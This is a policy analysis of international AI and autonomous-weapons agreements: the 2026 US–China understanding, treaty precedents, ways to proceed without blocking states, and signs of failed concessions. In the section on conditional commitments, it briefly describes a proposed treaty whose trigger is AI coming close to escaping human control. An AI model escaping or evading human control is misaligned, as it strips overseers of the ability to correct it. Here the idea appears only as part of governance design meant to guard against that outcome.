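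These descriptions would have different effects on a swarm of armed drones. If humans must be involved in every military decision, someone would have to approve each target. If a human is needed only to launch a major operation, an officer could send out the swarm and let it choose its own targets. Bessent did not say which decisions count as major or what a human must do to be involved. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clearly defined limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

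The Chinese account confirms less. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) relies on Xinhua, the state news agency, which reports Xi as saying that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and make sure that it always remains under human control. This is compatible with what Bessent described, but it states what Xi wants and does not mention military decisions.

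The leaders could have written the understanding down. On the same day, Trump, Xi and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, issued a joint declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". In November 2024, President Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included this in its written account of their meeting. The 2026 understanding may have gone unwritten because officials ran out of time, or because the two militaries could not agree on the wording.

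Because there is almost no chance of detection, the formula predicts that the two countries will keep this promise only if they gain nothing by breaking it. They may gain nothing in major operations, where the promise is least needed because few leaders want a machine to start a war. They are much more likely to gain something in fast battle decisions, such as shooting down missiles, where an army that waits for human approval could lose.

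Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that they have also agreed to draw up an action plan for the wider relationship. The plan could include AI without requiring a treaty. The most useful additions would be short: a list of incidents that each side must report, a deadline in hours, a named office that will answer at any time, and one agreed sentence on which military decisions need a human. None of these would require an inspector or a Senate vote. Each government could at least tell whether the other had answered a call or missed a deadline, and could respond by withholding something small.

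## Going ahead without the blocking state

Many governments want more from an AI agreement than the United States and China accepted in 2026. They can keep offering concessions or act without the states that refuse. They have five main ways to act without those states and can combine them.

| Option | Precedent | When other states will take it seriously |
|---|---|---|
| Move to a forum that votes | Arms Trade Treaty, 2013 | The majority will hold together under pressure |
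| Conclude a treaty among the willing | Landmine ban, 1997 | Members gain even if the blocking state never joins |
| Make duties conditional on others joining | EU climate offer, 2009 | Members can afford to wait for the others |
| Restrict trade with outsiders | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Members control goods or markets that outsiders need |
| Leave the door open for later | Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Staying outside becomes less attractive over time |

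### Taking the text to a vote

In August 1996 India blocked the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in the Conference on Disarmament, a Geneva body that works by consensus. Australia took the same text to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, and the Assembly adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3. In 2013, after Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty, governments took that treaty to the Assembly too, which adopted it within a week by 154 votes to 3.

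Majority voting removes a state's formal veto, but the state can still put pressure on the other voters. In October 2025, members of the International Maritime Organization, which can decide by majority, were about to adopt a charge on ships' carbon emissions. The United States threatened the charge's supporters with tariffs, port fees and visa restrictions, and the members voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year. A majority won't survive this kind of pressure if its members support a measure only while they face no penalty for doing so.

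### The rule that starts a treaty

India lost little from its defeat in 1996, because the test ban's entry-into-force article gave it another veto. The treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it. These are the states that took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear reactors. India is one of them and has never signed. Russia, China and the United Kingdom had wanted the rule so that they would not be bound while India, Pakistan and Israel stayed free to test.

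By the end of 2025, 178 states had ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but only 35 of the 44 states that must ratify it before it can enter into force. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States had signed without ratifying, and India, North Korea and Pakistan had not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 and revoked its ratification in 2023, citing the American failure to ratify. If the treaty had needed ratification by any 60 states, it would have entered into force around 2000.

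The test ban has still had some effect. Its members pay for a worldwide network of stations that detect nuclear explosions, and between mid-1998 and the end of 2025 only North Korea announced a test. But the treaty's on-site inspections cannot begin until it enters into force.

To take effect, the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer needed 11 ratifications from states that together accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's consumption of the controlled chemicals in 1986. It did not require any particular country to ratify, and no single country consumed more than a third, so none could block the treaty alone.

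| | Nuclear test ban | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted | September 1996 | September 1987 |
| Needed to start | 44 named states | 11 states with two-thirds of consumption |
| Entered into force | Not yet | January 1989, with about 82 per cent of consumption |
| Cost of staying out | None | Loss of trade with members |
| Later changes | None possible before it starts | Faster phase-outs and more chemicals |

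The protocol also restricted trade with non-members. Members had to stop importing the chemicals from non-members within a year, and later stopped importing products that contained them, such as refrigerators. From 1993 they stopped selling the chemicals to non-members. A non-member could avoid the restrictions by proving that it met the same limits.

The economist Scott Barrett explained in his 2003 book *Environment and Statecraft* why the threshold and the trade limits worked together. Suppose the world has ten equal markets, and a country saves 5 by staying out of a treaty but loses 1 for every market that closes to it. It will stay out if only three others have joined, since it loses 3, but it is better off joining once seven have, since staying out would then lose it 7.

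If a treaty starts only when seven countries have ratified it, the first few therefore don't have to restrain themselves alone. Once it starts, the remaining three want to join. None of the seven wants to leave, because losing the other six markets would outweigh the 5 it would save.

The test ban had no such effect. States lost nothing by staying out while the treaty was not in force, and each state that withheld a required ratification made it safer for the others to do the same.

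Outsiders had reasons besides trade limits to join the Montreal Protocol. Poorer countries that used little of the ozone-depleting chemicals got ten extra years to meet the protocol's limits on them. In 1990 the members created a fund of $160 million for the first three years, with another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Taiwan, which could not join, followed the rules to protect its exports. Members moved the phase-out of the main chemicals up from 2000 to 1996. By 2009 every UN member had ratified the protocol.

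The Montreal Protocol is a limited precedent for AI because the United States was already inside. It was one of the largest producers and had pushed for the treaty, and its chemical companies expected to sell substitutes. Montreal shows how a group that includes the leaders can bring in other states, but it offers much less guidance on bringing in a leader that stays out.

### Three weapons bans without the major powers

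Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel landmines first tried the CCW, the consensus forum that now hosts the talks on autonomous weapons, but it produced only modest limits in 1996. Canada then invited willing governments to write a ban on their own. They met in Oslo in September 1997 under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. They refused American requests for an exception for Korea and a nine-year delay, and the United States did not sign.

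Norway led a similar process on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, after the CCW failed to agree on a mandate in 2006. The General Assembly called a conference to negotiate a ban on nuclear weapons and allowed it to make decisions by vote, and 122 states adopted the treaty in 2017.

| Ban | In force | Ratifications needed | Members by late 2025 | Major outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
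| Landmines | 1999 | 40 | About 165, including five that were leaving | United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel |
| Cluster munitions | 2010 | 30 | About 110 | The same six, and Ukraine |
| Nuclear weapons | 2021 | 50 | 74 | All nine nuclear-armed states |

The landmine ban changed the behaviour of some countries that had not joined it. The legal trade in anti-personnel mines almost ended, even among non-members. The United States, which did not join, apparently used these mines only once between the 1991 Gulf War and 2024, in Afghanistan in 2002, and for years it spent more than any other country on clearing them. The recorded number of people killed or injured by mines and similar explosives fell from about 9,200 in 1999 to about 3,500 in 2013, though clearance funding and the end of several wars also explain part of the fall.

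These changes were easiest to reverse when a state outside the treaty went to war. Russia has laid mines across large areas of Ukraine since 2022. President Biden restored limits on American use in 2022, but agreed in November 2024 to send mines to Ukraine. Recorded casualties rose to about 6,300 in 2024.

The cluster munitions ban had similar but weaker effects. A month after governments adopted it in 2008, the Pentagon announced that it would stop using most of its existing cluster munitions within ten years. The last American manufacturer ended production in 2016, partly because of falling orders. But the Pentagon abandoned its deadline in 2017, the United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023, and Russia and Ukraine have both used them in their war.

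The Convention on Cluster Munitions also made it harder to reach a weaker agreement for states outside it. In 2011 the United States, Russia, China and others supported a CCW protocol that would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980. About 50 states, most of them members of the stricter treaty, used the consensus rule to block the protocol because it would have legitimised newer ones. This preserved a clear standard, but countries outside the ban kept old weapons that the protocol would have made them destroy.

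The nuclear ban has changed outsiders' behaviour least. No nuclear-armed state has given up a warhead because of it, and several are expanding their arsenals. Supporters point to banks and pension funds that have stopped investing in companies that make nuclear weapons. The members had scheduled their first review conference for November 2026, according to UA.News' *UN Committee Backs Japan’s Nuclear Disarmament Resolution* (2026).

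The three bans suggest that states outside a treaty copy its rules when they give up little by doing so. Anti-personnel mines were useful to the American military but not central to it, while nuclear weapons are central to the security policy of every state that has them.

### The withdrawals of 2025

In the summer of 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the landmine treaty. All five border Russia or its ally Belarus. They argued that they could not give up a defensive weapon that Russia was using nearby. Lithuania had already left the cluster munitions treaty in March, becoming the first country to do so.

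A state can leave the landmine treaty six months after giving notice, but if it is at war when the six months end, it must remain a member until the war is over. The five countries were at peace and could leave. Ukraine was at war, so instead of withdrawing it announced that it was suspending the treaty. The treaty has no provision for suspension, and other members objected.

Five of the treaty's roughly 165 members left, which is not a collapse, and Norway chose to stay although it also borders Russia. But members had accepted a duty that applied whatever Russia did, and those most exposed to Russia left when the risk grew. Finland and Poland had joined only in 2012, after hesitating for years for the same reason.

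An AI agreement among willing states would face this problem wherever restraint gives an outsider a military advantage. Its drafters could let a member suspend a particular duty towards a state that attacks it while keeping its other duties. This would weaken the ban when it matters most, but the member would still have to report and clear its weapons, whereas a country that leaves the agreement has no duties under it.

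### The majority on autonomous weapons

On 29 October 2026, the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution on autonomous weapons by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it. The Times of Israel's *UN to debate rules for ‘killer robots’* lists China, Iran and Saudi Arabia among those that abstained.

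The committee has voted on the subject every year since 2023. The figures for earlier years come from the United Nations' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023) and Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) and *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025).

| Year | For | Against | Abstained | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
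| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | A report on what states think |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Talks in New York open to all states |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Finish the elements "with a view to future negotiation" |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | "Advance to negotiations on an instrument" |

Support stayed almost level while the request grew from a report to negotiations, but the opponents changed. India voted against the first resolution but was not among the opponents in 2026, while the United States went from supporting the effort to opposing it. Small changes in the totals mean little, since the 156 votes in favor in November 2025 rose to 164 when the full Assembly voted a few weeks later (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2025).

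The 163 governments voted for a resolution that asked the CCW itself to negotiate, so they were not voting to leave it. Three weeks later, the Review Conference agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument. A News quotes the Red Cross urging states to "find a way to deliver" on the committee's call.

One way is to call a conference under Article 8 of the convention. It would be open to every state, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), which would help non-parties such as Egypt. Egypt's delegates shouted at the conference president in November over the exclusion of non-parties, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which relays a Guardian report. But Article 8 would avoid only the veto on starting talks, since adopting a protocol would still take consensus.

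The General Assembly could instead call its own conference with a two-thirds rule, as it did for the nuclear ban. Or a few governments could invite the rest to a separate process, as Canada and Norway did. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama could be the core group. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) reports that they jointly proposed 25 days of treaty negotiations in 2027. However, they proposed holding them inside the CCW, so some of the seven might not leave it.

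Opinions differ on when to go ahead without the blocking state. After the November conference, Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, concluded that states serious about protecting people would now have to look elsewhere. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, is more cautious. He told Deen (2026), in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, that a separate process depends on what the CCW produces in 2027 and 2028, and on whether the majority is willing to act if it produces nothing.

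Fewer states would probably join a treaty than support one. The nuclear ban received 122 votes in 2017 and had 74 members eight years later, equal to 61 per cent of the vote. At that rate, 163 votes would lead to about 100 members. Which states joined would matter more than how many. Antena 3 lists the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye as makers of AI weapons that preferred a non-binding agreement. The same report counts European and NATO states among those willing to consider a protocol, so some of these positions may be flexible. China also showed some willingness to consider one.

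China's decision on whether to join a treaty on autonomous weapons could matter a great deal. China abstained on the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013 but joined it in 2020, a year after President Trump announced that the United States would not ratify it. It could see a similar diplomatic opportunity in an autonomous weapons treaty. The French researcher Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, quoted in The Times of Israel, calls China's position "carefully cultivated ambiguity", which leaves it room to join.

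Even a well-supported treaty would have less influence on outsiders than the landmine ban had. Mines were an old weapon with visible victims, whereas Deen quotes the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, calling drones "the biggest battlefield innovation in a generation". Russia is very unlikely to give up autonomy in drones just because a hundred other countries have. Members would also struggle to check one another's compliance, because a software update can make a remotely piloted drone autonomous.

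The treaty could still affect the armies of American allies that joined it. Their lawyers would have to decide whether their soldiers could share targets with an American system that the treaty prohibited. The cluster munitions ban addressed a similar problem by letting members take part in joint operations with non-members, a concession to the United States, which had not taken part in the negotiations.

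The majority's threat to leave the CCW is only partly credible. The majority has a draft text, a possible core group and enough votes, but it has accepted a mandate that runs until late 2028, and the more ambitious governments disagree on what to do next. They could strengthen the threat without leaving by starting now to prepare a conference for early 2029, with a host, a budget and voting rules. The General Assembly's talks in New York in May 2025 drew 96 states, so such meetings are feasible, but the 2025 resolution did not provide for any more.

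### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager, Ben Harack, Anka Reuel and colleagues, contains the fullest proposal for using trade in an AI agreement. A new International AI Organization would write minimum standards for civilian AI, check whether each country's regulator enforces them, and certify the countries that pass. It would not license companies or inspect individual projects, so governments would keep control of their own industries.

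Two trade measures would give the certificate its value. Members would refuse imports from uncertified countries if the goods were made using AI not held to the standards. They would also stop exporting specialised chips and other inputs to those countries. Both measures could be conditions of certification, so a member that didn't apply them would lose its certificate.

Parts of this system exist in other fields. The American aviation authority bars a country's airlines from opening new routes to the United States if it finds that the country supervises them badly. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, publishes lists of countries that fall short, and banks become more reluctant to deal with those countries. Neither body needs a country's consent to judge it deficient.

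The import ban would be the hardest part to operate. Customs officers can find out whether a refrigerator contains a banned chemical, but they can't tell by inspecting a car whether it was designed with an uncertified AI model. The Montreal Protocol's members considered a similar ban on goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFCs, and decided in 1993 that it was not feasible. Access to AI services and chips would be easier to restrict, since a seller has to know who the customer is.

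The main condition in the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, a proposal associated with Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, is a level of danger. Barten proposed in 2024 that signatories, including at least the United States and China, agree to halt unsafe training once AI came close to escaping human control. In their 2025 review, Scholefield and colleagues developed this into a treaty with a compute threshold. Above that threshold, a network of national AI safety institutes would oversee audits and could order a pause.

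A government might sign this more readily than an immediate halt, because it would give up nothing until the danger appeared. But someone has to decide when the danger has appeared, and the companies closest to that point would have the strongest reason to deny it. The treaty also needs both leading powers from the start, so it makes it easier for them to agree but doesn't let other states go ahead without them.

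Governments could instead make their commitments depend on who else joins. For example, members' limits on training runs could take effect only once countries with a set share of the world's computing power had ratified. The EU did something similar on climate when it offered to cut its emissions by 20 per cent by 2020, or by 30 per cent if other rich countries made comparable cuts. It judged that they had not, and kept to 20. The extra 10 points were too small an incentive to change any large country's policy.

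### Would exclusion hurt?

Copying the Montreal threshold for AI would give the United States a veto. Epoch AI estimates that about 72 per cent of recent AI computing power has gone to the United States, 10 per cent to China and 18 per cent to all other countries. If a treaty needed ratification by countries with two-thirds of that computing power, it could take effect without China but not without the United States. For the other countries to bring it into force without either of them, the threshold would have to be 18 per cent or lower.

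The trade measures would have the same weakness. If one country accounts for seven of the ten markets in Barrett's example, the other three can take only 3 from it, less than the 5 it saves by staying out.

But outsiders need customers and suppliers as well as computing power. The United States accounts for about a quarter of the world economy, so its AI companies have a large potential market abroad. The table shows what different groups of members could withhold.

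| State left outside | What members could withhold | Why it might not work |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Dutch and Japanese chipmaking machines, Taiwanese chips, Korean memory, the European market | These governments rely on American protection and technology |
| China | American chips and software, and the machines of American allies | Much of this is already restricted, and China can withhold critical minerals |
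| A smaller country | Chips, cloud services and investment | It may find another supplier |

The leverage in the first row is weaker in practice than on paper. A Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of the machines that Taiwan needs to produce the most advanced chips. But those machines contain American parts, which lets Washington control where they go, and Taiwan is not going to cut off the United States, which it relies on to deter a Chinese invasion.

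The European market is a more realistic means of pressure. The EU has about a sixth of the world economy and already requires foreign companies to follow the AI Act if they sell there. But a company can respond by selling a compliant version in Europe and training whatever it likes at home, so market rules regulate products better than they regulate development.

Europe has also backed down in this kind of dispute before. In 2012 it began charging foreign airlines for the carbon they emitted on flights to and from Europe. China forbade its airlines to pay, and Congress gave the US transport secretary the power to forbid American airlines to pay. Later that year, the European Commission proposed suspending the charge for flights from other continents.

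A group that included the United States would have much more success with smaller countries. In 2023 and 2024, G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, removed Chinese equipment and sold its Chinese investments to keep access to American technology. Excluding a country from technology gives it a reason to join an agreement only if joining would restore its access. American chip controls have slowed China but have not given it a reason to sign anything, because Washington never offered to lift them in return for limits on AI.

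If the United States stayed out of an agreement, the members probably could not make exclusion harmful enough to change American policy on frontier training. If only China stayed out, members including the United States could do it real harm, though China's own chips and its control of minerals would limit that harm. Trager and colleagues' design is therefore most useful after the two leading powers have agreed, for stopping developers from moving elsewhere.

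### A weak seat or an empty chair

Supporters of waiting argue that a treaty without the leading developers may bind none of the countries that matter. If fifty countries with no frontier laboratories promise not to train dangerous models, the danger remains the same. The treaty may even do harm if voters believe that governments have dealt with the problem, or if officials spend years on it that they could have spent persuading Washington. The test ban's defenders can add that willing countries would have gained little from a treaty that left out the countries most likely to test.

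The argument for going ahead is that if everyone else requires a state's participation, that state can decide what the text says and may still not join. The Council of Europe made a concession on companies, but the United States has not yet ratified the resulting treaty. By Løvold's account, the majority in Geneva gave up the terms "protocol", "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" in a single night and got a promise of further talks. If a blocking state knows the others will never leave the talks, it has no reason to offer more.

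Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different clauses. Willing states lose little by going ahead with limits on governments' own use of AI. Product rules can also work without the largest producer if the members' market is big enough. Limits on frontier training still depend on the United States and China taking part, so negotiators have to keep trying to persuade both.

Autonomous weapons fall in between. A treaty would restrain its members and might influence some of their allies, but it would leave states bordering Russia exposed if they joined, and the landmine withdrawals suggest they would refuse to join or would withdraw in a crisis. A treaty that prohibited only weapons that target people, or whose behavior no commander can predict, would restrict these states less than a general ban on autonomous weapons.

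Governments that go ahead can make it easier for the others to join later. The Non-Proliferation Treaty entered into force in 1970 without France and China. It defined a nuclear-weapon state as one that had tested a weapon before 1967, which included both countries, so they could join without giving up their weapons. Both did so in 1992, and the treaty's text did not have to change. An AI treaty could likewise set out in advance the inspection rules, voting rights and transition period for any country with a large share of the world's computing power. The absent state would then know the terms of joining, and it could not raise its demands by staying away.

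## Recognising when concessions have failed

Concessions to a blocking state have failed for six main reasons, and signs of trouble usually appeared before the text was final. The best-known examples are three treaties that other governments changed partly to suit the United States, which then did not join them.

### The state takes the concession and stays out

A concession can satisfy a country's negotiators without winning a single vote in the legislature that has to approve the treaty.

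| Treaty | What the others conceded | What the United States did |
|---|---|---|
| Seabed mining agreement, 1994 | No compulsory transfer of mining technology, no production limits, no duty to finance a UN mining company, and a guaranteed American seat on the governing council | Signed in 1994, but the Senate has never voted on it |
| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | Trade in emission allowances, credits for cuts made abroad, six gases counted together, and targets averaged over five years | Signed in 1998 and rejected it in 2001 |
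| Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court, 1998 | Priority for national courts, judges' approval for cases the prosecutor opens alone, one-year suspensions by the UN Security Council, and protection for secret information | Voted against it in 1998, signed in 2000, and announced in 2002 that it would not join |

In 1995, the parties to the UN's climate convention agreed to negotiate new limits for industrialised countries only, a decision known as the Berlin Mandate. In July 1997, less than five months before the final session in Kyoto, the U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 98* (1997) set two conditions for an American signature: new commitments from developing countries and no serious harm to the American economy. Sixty-five senators sponsored the resolution, which passed 95 to 0.

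The concessions in Kyoto made emission cuts cheaper, which helped with the second condition. Meeting the first would have required reopening the Berlin Mandate, which developing countries would have refused to do. President Clinton signed the protocol but never sent it to the Senate. The warning sign was that the draft did not meet a published condition.

A state's conditions for joining an agreement can lose their force over time. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *What Happened to Byrd-Hagel?* notes that the resolution also covered later climate agreements, but that it seems to have played no part when the Trump administration and the Senate considered whether to stay in the Paris Agreement. Negotiators should check whether an old condition still matters before they design a new treaty around it.

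Other governments removed nearly every American objection to the seabed mining rules in the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. The convention also covers shipping, fishing and coastal waters, but President Reagan refused to sign it because of the mining rules. The 1994 agreement rewrote those rules and gave the United States a place in a group of four large mineral consumers, any three of which can block a council decision. The Senate's foreign relations committee approved both treaties in 2004 and 2007, but the full Senate did not vote. In 2012, 34 senators, just enough to defeat a treaty, declared their opposition.

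The warning sign was that the United States already had most of what it wanted from the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea without joining it. Reagan had announced in 1983 that the country would follow the convention's rules on navigation and other traditional uses of the sea, and expected other countries to do the same. Joining would have added little, so no president had a strong reason to fight for the Senate votes.

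The Rome Statute's drafters made many concessions but refused the one that mattered most to the United States, which was to bar the International Criminal Court from trying citizens of a state outside the treaty without that state's consent. Under the statute, the court can try anyone accused of a crime on a member's territory. The American delegation accepted each safeguard and then repeated the same demand, which was the sign that the concessions had failed.

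The United States even used one of the concessions, the Security Council's power to suspend cases, without joining. In 2002 it threatened to veto peacekeeping missions until the Council used that power to give peacekeepers from non-member countries a year's protection. The Council renewed the protection once.

Still, other states benefited from some of these concessions. Almost all the early members of the Law of the Sea Convention were developing countries, but Germany, Japan, France, Russia and the United Kingdom had joined by the end of 1997. The EU was sceptical of emissions trading in Kyoto but opened its own carbon market in 2005. Negotiators lose less from a failed concession if several hesitant states wanted it.

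States can also ask for evidence before they concede. If an American negotiator says that a change will make ratification possible, other states could ask for a committee hearing or a public letter from senators of both parties. If no senator will say that the change matters, it probably won't affect ratification.

### A new government withdraws its support

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran depended on one American president. In March 2015, four months before the talks ended, 47 Republican senators published a letter warning Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke the deal "with the stroke of a pen". President Trump left it in 2018. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts that inspectors confirmed Iran was still complying at first, but that it complied less as American sanctions intensified.

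The order in which the two sides carried out their promises made this worse for Iran. It shipped out almost all its enriched uranium and dismantled about two-thirds of its centrifuges before the sanctions ended in January 2016. American sanctions relief depended on waivers that the president had to renew every few months, so a new president could end it by not renewing them.

Slow ratification increases the risk that a government will change before a treaty takes effect. The United States and Russia signed START II, which would have cut their long-range nuclear weapons, in January 1993. The Senate approved it in 1996, but the Russian parliament did so only in 2000 and attached conditions. Russia had changed presidents just before that vote, the United States did so within a year after it, and the treaty never entered into force. On AI, American support for the Council of Europe's treaty rested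 on an executive order that lasted less than fifteen months.

Negotiators should worry if the main opposition party rejects the text, or if a government plans to carry it out through measures that its successor could cancel alone. They can divide each side's duties into instalments, so that neither has given everything when the other's government changes. They can also involve the opposition early. The Senate's 1997 resolution called for a bipartisan group of senators to monitor the climate talks. Early involvement would make a surprise less likely, though it would not have saved Kyoto.

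### The text requires nothing new

If every government strikes out whatever would force it to change, the remaining text describes what they all do already. Russia's Kyoto target is an extreme case. Russia promised not to exceed its 1990 emissions, but its emissions had already fallen by about a third since then as its economy collapsed. It could meet the target without any effort and have allowances left to sell.

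The political scientist Radoslav Dimitrov calls some international bodies "empty". In an interview with Andrée and Katz-Rosene (2021), in *Multilateral Agreements and Institutions in Global Ecopolitics*, he gives the example of the UN Forum on Forests. Governments created the forum in 2000, after failing to agree on a forest treaty at the 1992 Rio summit. He says states use such bodies as an excuse to say nothing else is needed.

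An agreement that creates no new duties can still have some value. Hoxtell notes that the Council of Europe's AI treaty creates no new rights, but thinks judges could use it to apply existing ones to AI, for example to stop a system from replacing a human decision. That benefit depends on courts in the member states. It would be much smaller in an agreement between two rival powers, where no judge is likely to hear a case.

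The Senate's resolution asked for a detailed explanation of any laws or regulations needed to carry out a climate agreement, along with an analysis of the costs. A chair could test a draft AI agreement by asking every delegation for the same list. If all the lists are empty, the text is shallow for everyone. Negotiators can then add one specific duty with a date, such as publishing a register of the AI systems that government agencies use. If nobody will accept even that, a declaration would achieve as much as a treaty without years of ratification.

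### Agreed words hide a disagreement

There may be no possible agreement that two governments both prefer to no deal, yet neither wants to be blamed for ending the talks. They then look for wording that each can explain differently at home.

Bodansky and Diringer (2010), in *The Evolution of Multilateral Regimes*, describe how this happened on climate. In Bali in 2007, governments promised an "agreed outcome" within two years but did not specify whether it would be binding. Many came to expect a treaty. In Copenhagen in 2009, the formal talks produced no agreement. A group of leaders wrote a non-binding text, the Copenhagen Accord, which the conference did not formally adopt.

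Vague wording worked better in Durban in 2011, where governments agreed to negotiate "a protocol, another legal instrument or an agreed outcome with legal force" by 2015 and met that deadline with the Paris Agreement. The wording was hardly clearer than in Bali, but the United States and China had moved closer and announced their emission targets together in November 2014. Ambiguous wording can therefore give governments useful time if their positions are likely to change before the deadline. The new mandate on autonomous weapons also depends on such a change.

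The sign of a failed concession is that two delegations explain the same word differently on the day they adopt it. A chair can expose the disagreement earlier by asking each delegation to state in writing how the draft applies to the same set of cases. For a limit on AI training, the cases could include a training run split between two countries, or a new model trained on an older model's outputs. If the answers differ on the cases that matter most, the parties should narrow the text to the cases they agree on.

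### One concession leads to further demands

A concession shows other states how much the negotiators are willing to give up. If it fails and the agreement loses a large participant, those states gain bargaining power, because the agreement is then less able to withstand losing another.

After President Bush rejected Kyoto in March 2001, Russia and Japan could each stop the protocol by keeping it below its 55 per cent emissions threshold. Australia also stayed out until 2007, which left the other industrialised countries with about 62 per cent, including Japan's 8.5 per cent.

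Russia and Japan could together block the Kyoto Protocol, and they used this power to get more credit for carbon that their forests absorbed. In Bonn in July 2001, the parties let Japan count up to 13 million tonnes of carbon a year from managed forests, and Russia 17.6 million. Russia asked for more, and in Marrakesh that November the parties raised its limit to 33 million. These allowances reduced the cuts the protocol required, even though the United States, which had first asked for flexibility, had already left.

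The seabed agreement did not set off a similar series of demands. Its drafters made one package of changes, mostly to general rules that several industrialised countries had objected to. Under Kyoto, by contrast, each country had its own forest limit, so each government could compare its limit with its neighbour's.

A chair should be concerned when delegations begin to cite another state's exemption as a precedent, or hold back their final positions until they see what others receive. It helps to offer any exemption to every state that meets a published test, and to settle all exemptions on the same day. In an AI treaty, for example, a longer transition period could apply to any country with less than a set share of the world's computing power. Countries above that share would have no basis for requesting it.

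### The technology outruns the timetable

AI systems may change a great deal during a two-year negotiation. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) puts the doubling time of this measure at roughly four months. If that trend held, six doublings over two years would increase task length 64-fold, for example from two days' work to about six months' work.

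That figure is very sensitive to the doubling time. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), found a doubling time of 4.2 months for a stricter version of the measure, in which the model must succeed 80 per cent of the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave 89 days for the period since 2024 and about 196 days since 2019. Over two years, doubling every 89 days would mean growth of about 290-fold, while doubling every 196 days would mean about 13-fold. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so nobody knows whether the trend still holds for the most capable models.

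The length of tasks that AI systems can complete does not directly measure how dangerous they are. It matters a lot for a limit on frontier training or an agreement about autonomous agents, and much less for rules on drones. But even on the lowest estimate, the draft agreement would cover systems far weaker than those in use when it takes effect.

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no separate rules for general-purpose models such as the one behind ChatGPT, so legislators had to add them while debating the bill. They could do so because the EU's legislature votes by majority. Updating a text is harder where every state must agree. The Wassenaar Arrangement coordinates export controls on weapons and technology with military uses, and its members revise the control lists by consensus. Wasil and colleagues report accusations that Russia has blocked updates. Some members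 have since adopted matching controls on newer technology outside the arrangement.

A draft is at risk if it contains technical limits but no quick way to change them, or if new systems appear between sessions and delegates can't say whether the draft covers them. Negotiators can put these limits in an annex that the parties revise by majority vote. A blocking state may refuse this because it would lose control over how strict the treaty becomes. Cihon and colleagues mention other options, including regular renegotiation and sunset clauses, under which a rule ends on a set date unless the parties renew it. A sunset clause prevents a state from preserving an outdated rule simply by objecting to a new one.

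### Can a weak text become stronger?

The usual defence of a weak agreement is that governments can strengthen it later. They have sometimes done so, but it can take decades.

| Subject | First text | What came later |
|---|---|---|
| Ozone layer | 1985 convention without limits | Cuts agreed in 1987 and a full phase-out in 1990 |
| Air pollution in Europe and North America | 1979 convention on monitoring and research | Limits on sulphur in 1985, and on several pollutants together in 1999 |
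| Human rights in Europe | 1950 convention with an optional court | A court that all members must accept |
| Trade | 1947 tariff agreement without a court | Binding rulings on disputes from 1995 |
| Climate | 1992 convention with a non-binding aim | Binding targets for industrialised countries in 1997, then targets that each country chooses |
| Forests | 1992 non-binding principles | Further non-binding texts |
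| Biological weapons | 1972 ban without inspections | Still no inspections |

Bodansky and Diringer think regimes usually grow because states come to trust them. The European Court of Human Rights found its first violation 18 years after governments adopted the convention, and by 1970 it had issued only nine judgments. Forty years later it was issuing more than 1,500 decisions a year. Each state could decide when to accept the court's authority, so those that were ready did not have to wait for the others.

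Bodansky and Diringer's paper is a set of examples, most of them successes, so it can't show how often weak agreements grow. They warn that growth is not inevitable and that some regimes go backwards. They also suggest that the climate talks stalled partly because governments moved to binding targets before they had built enough trust.

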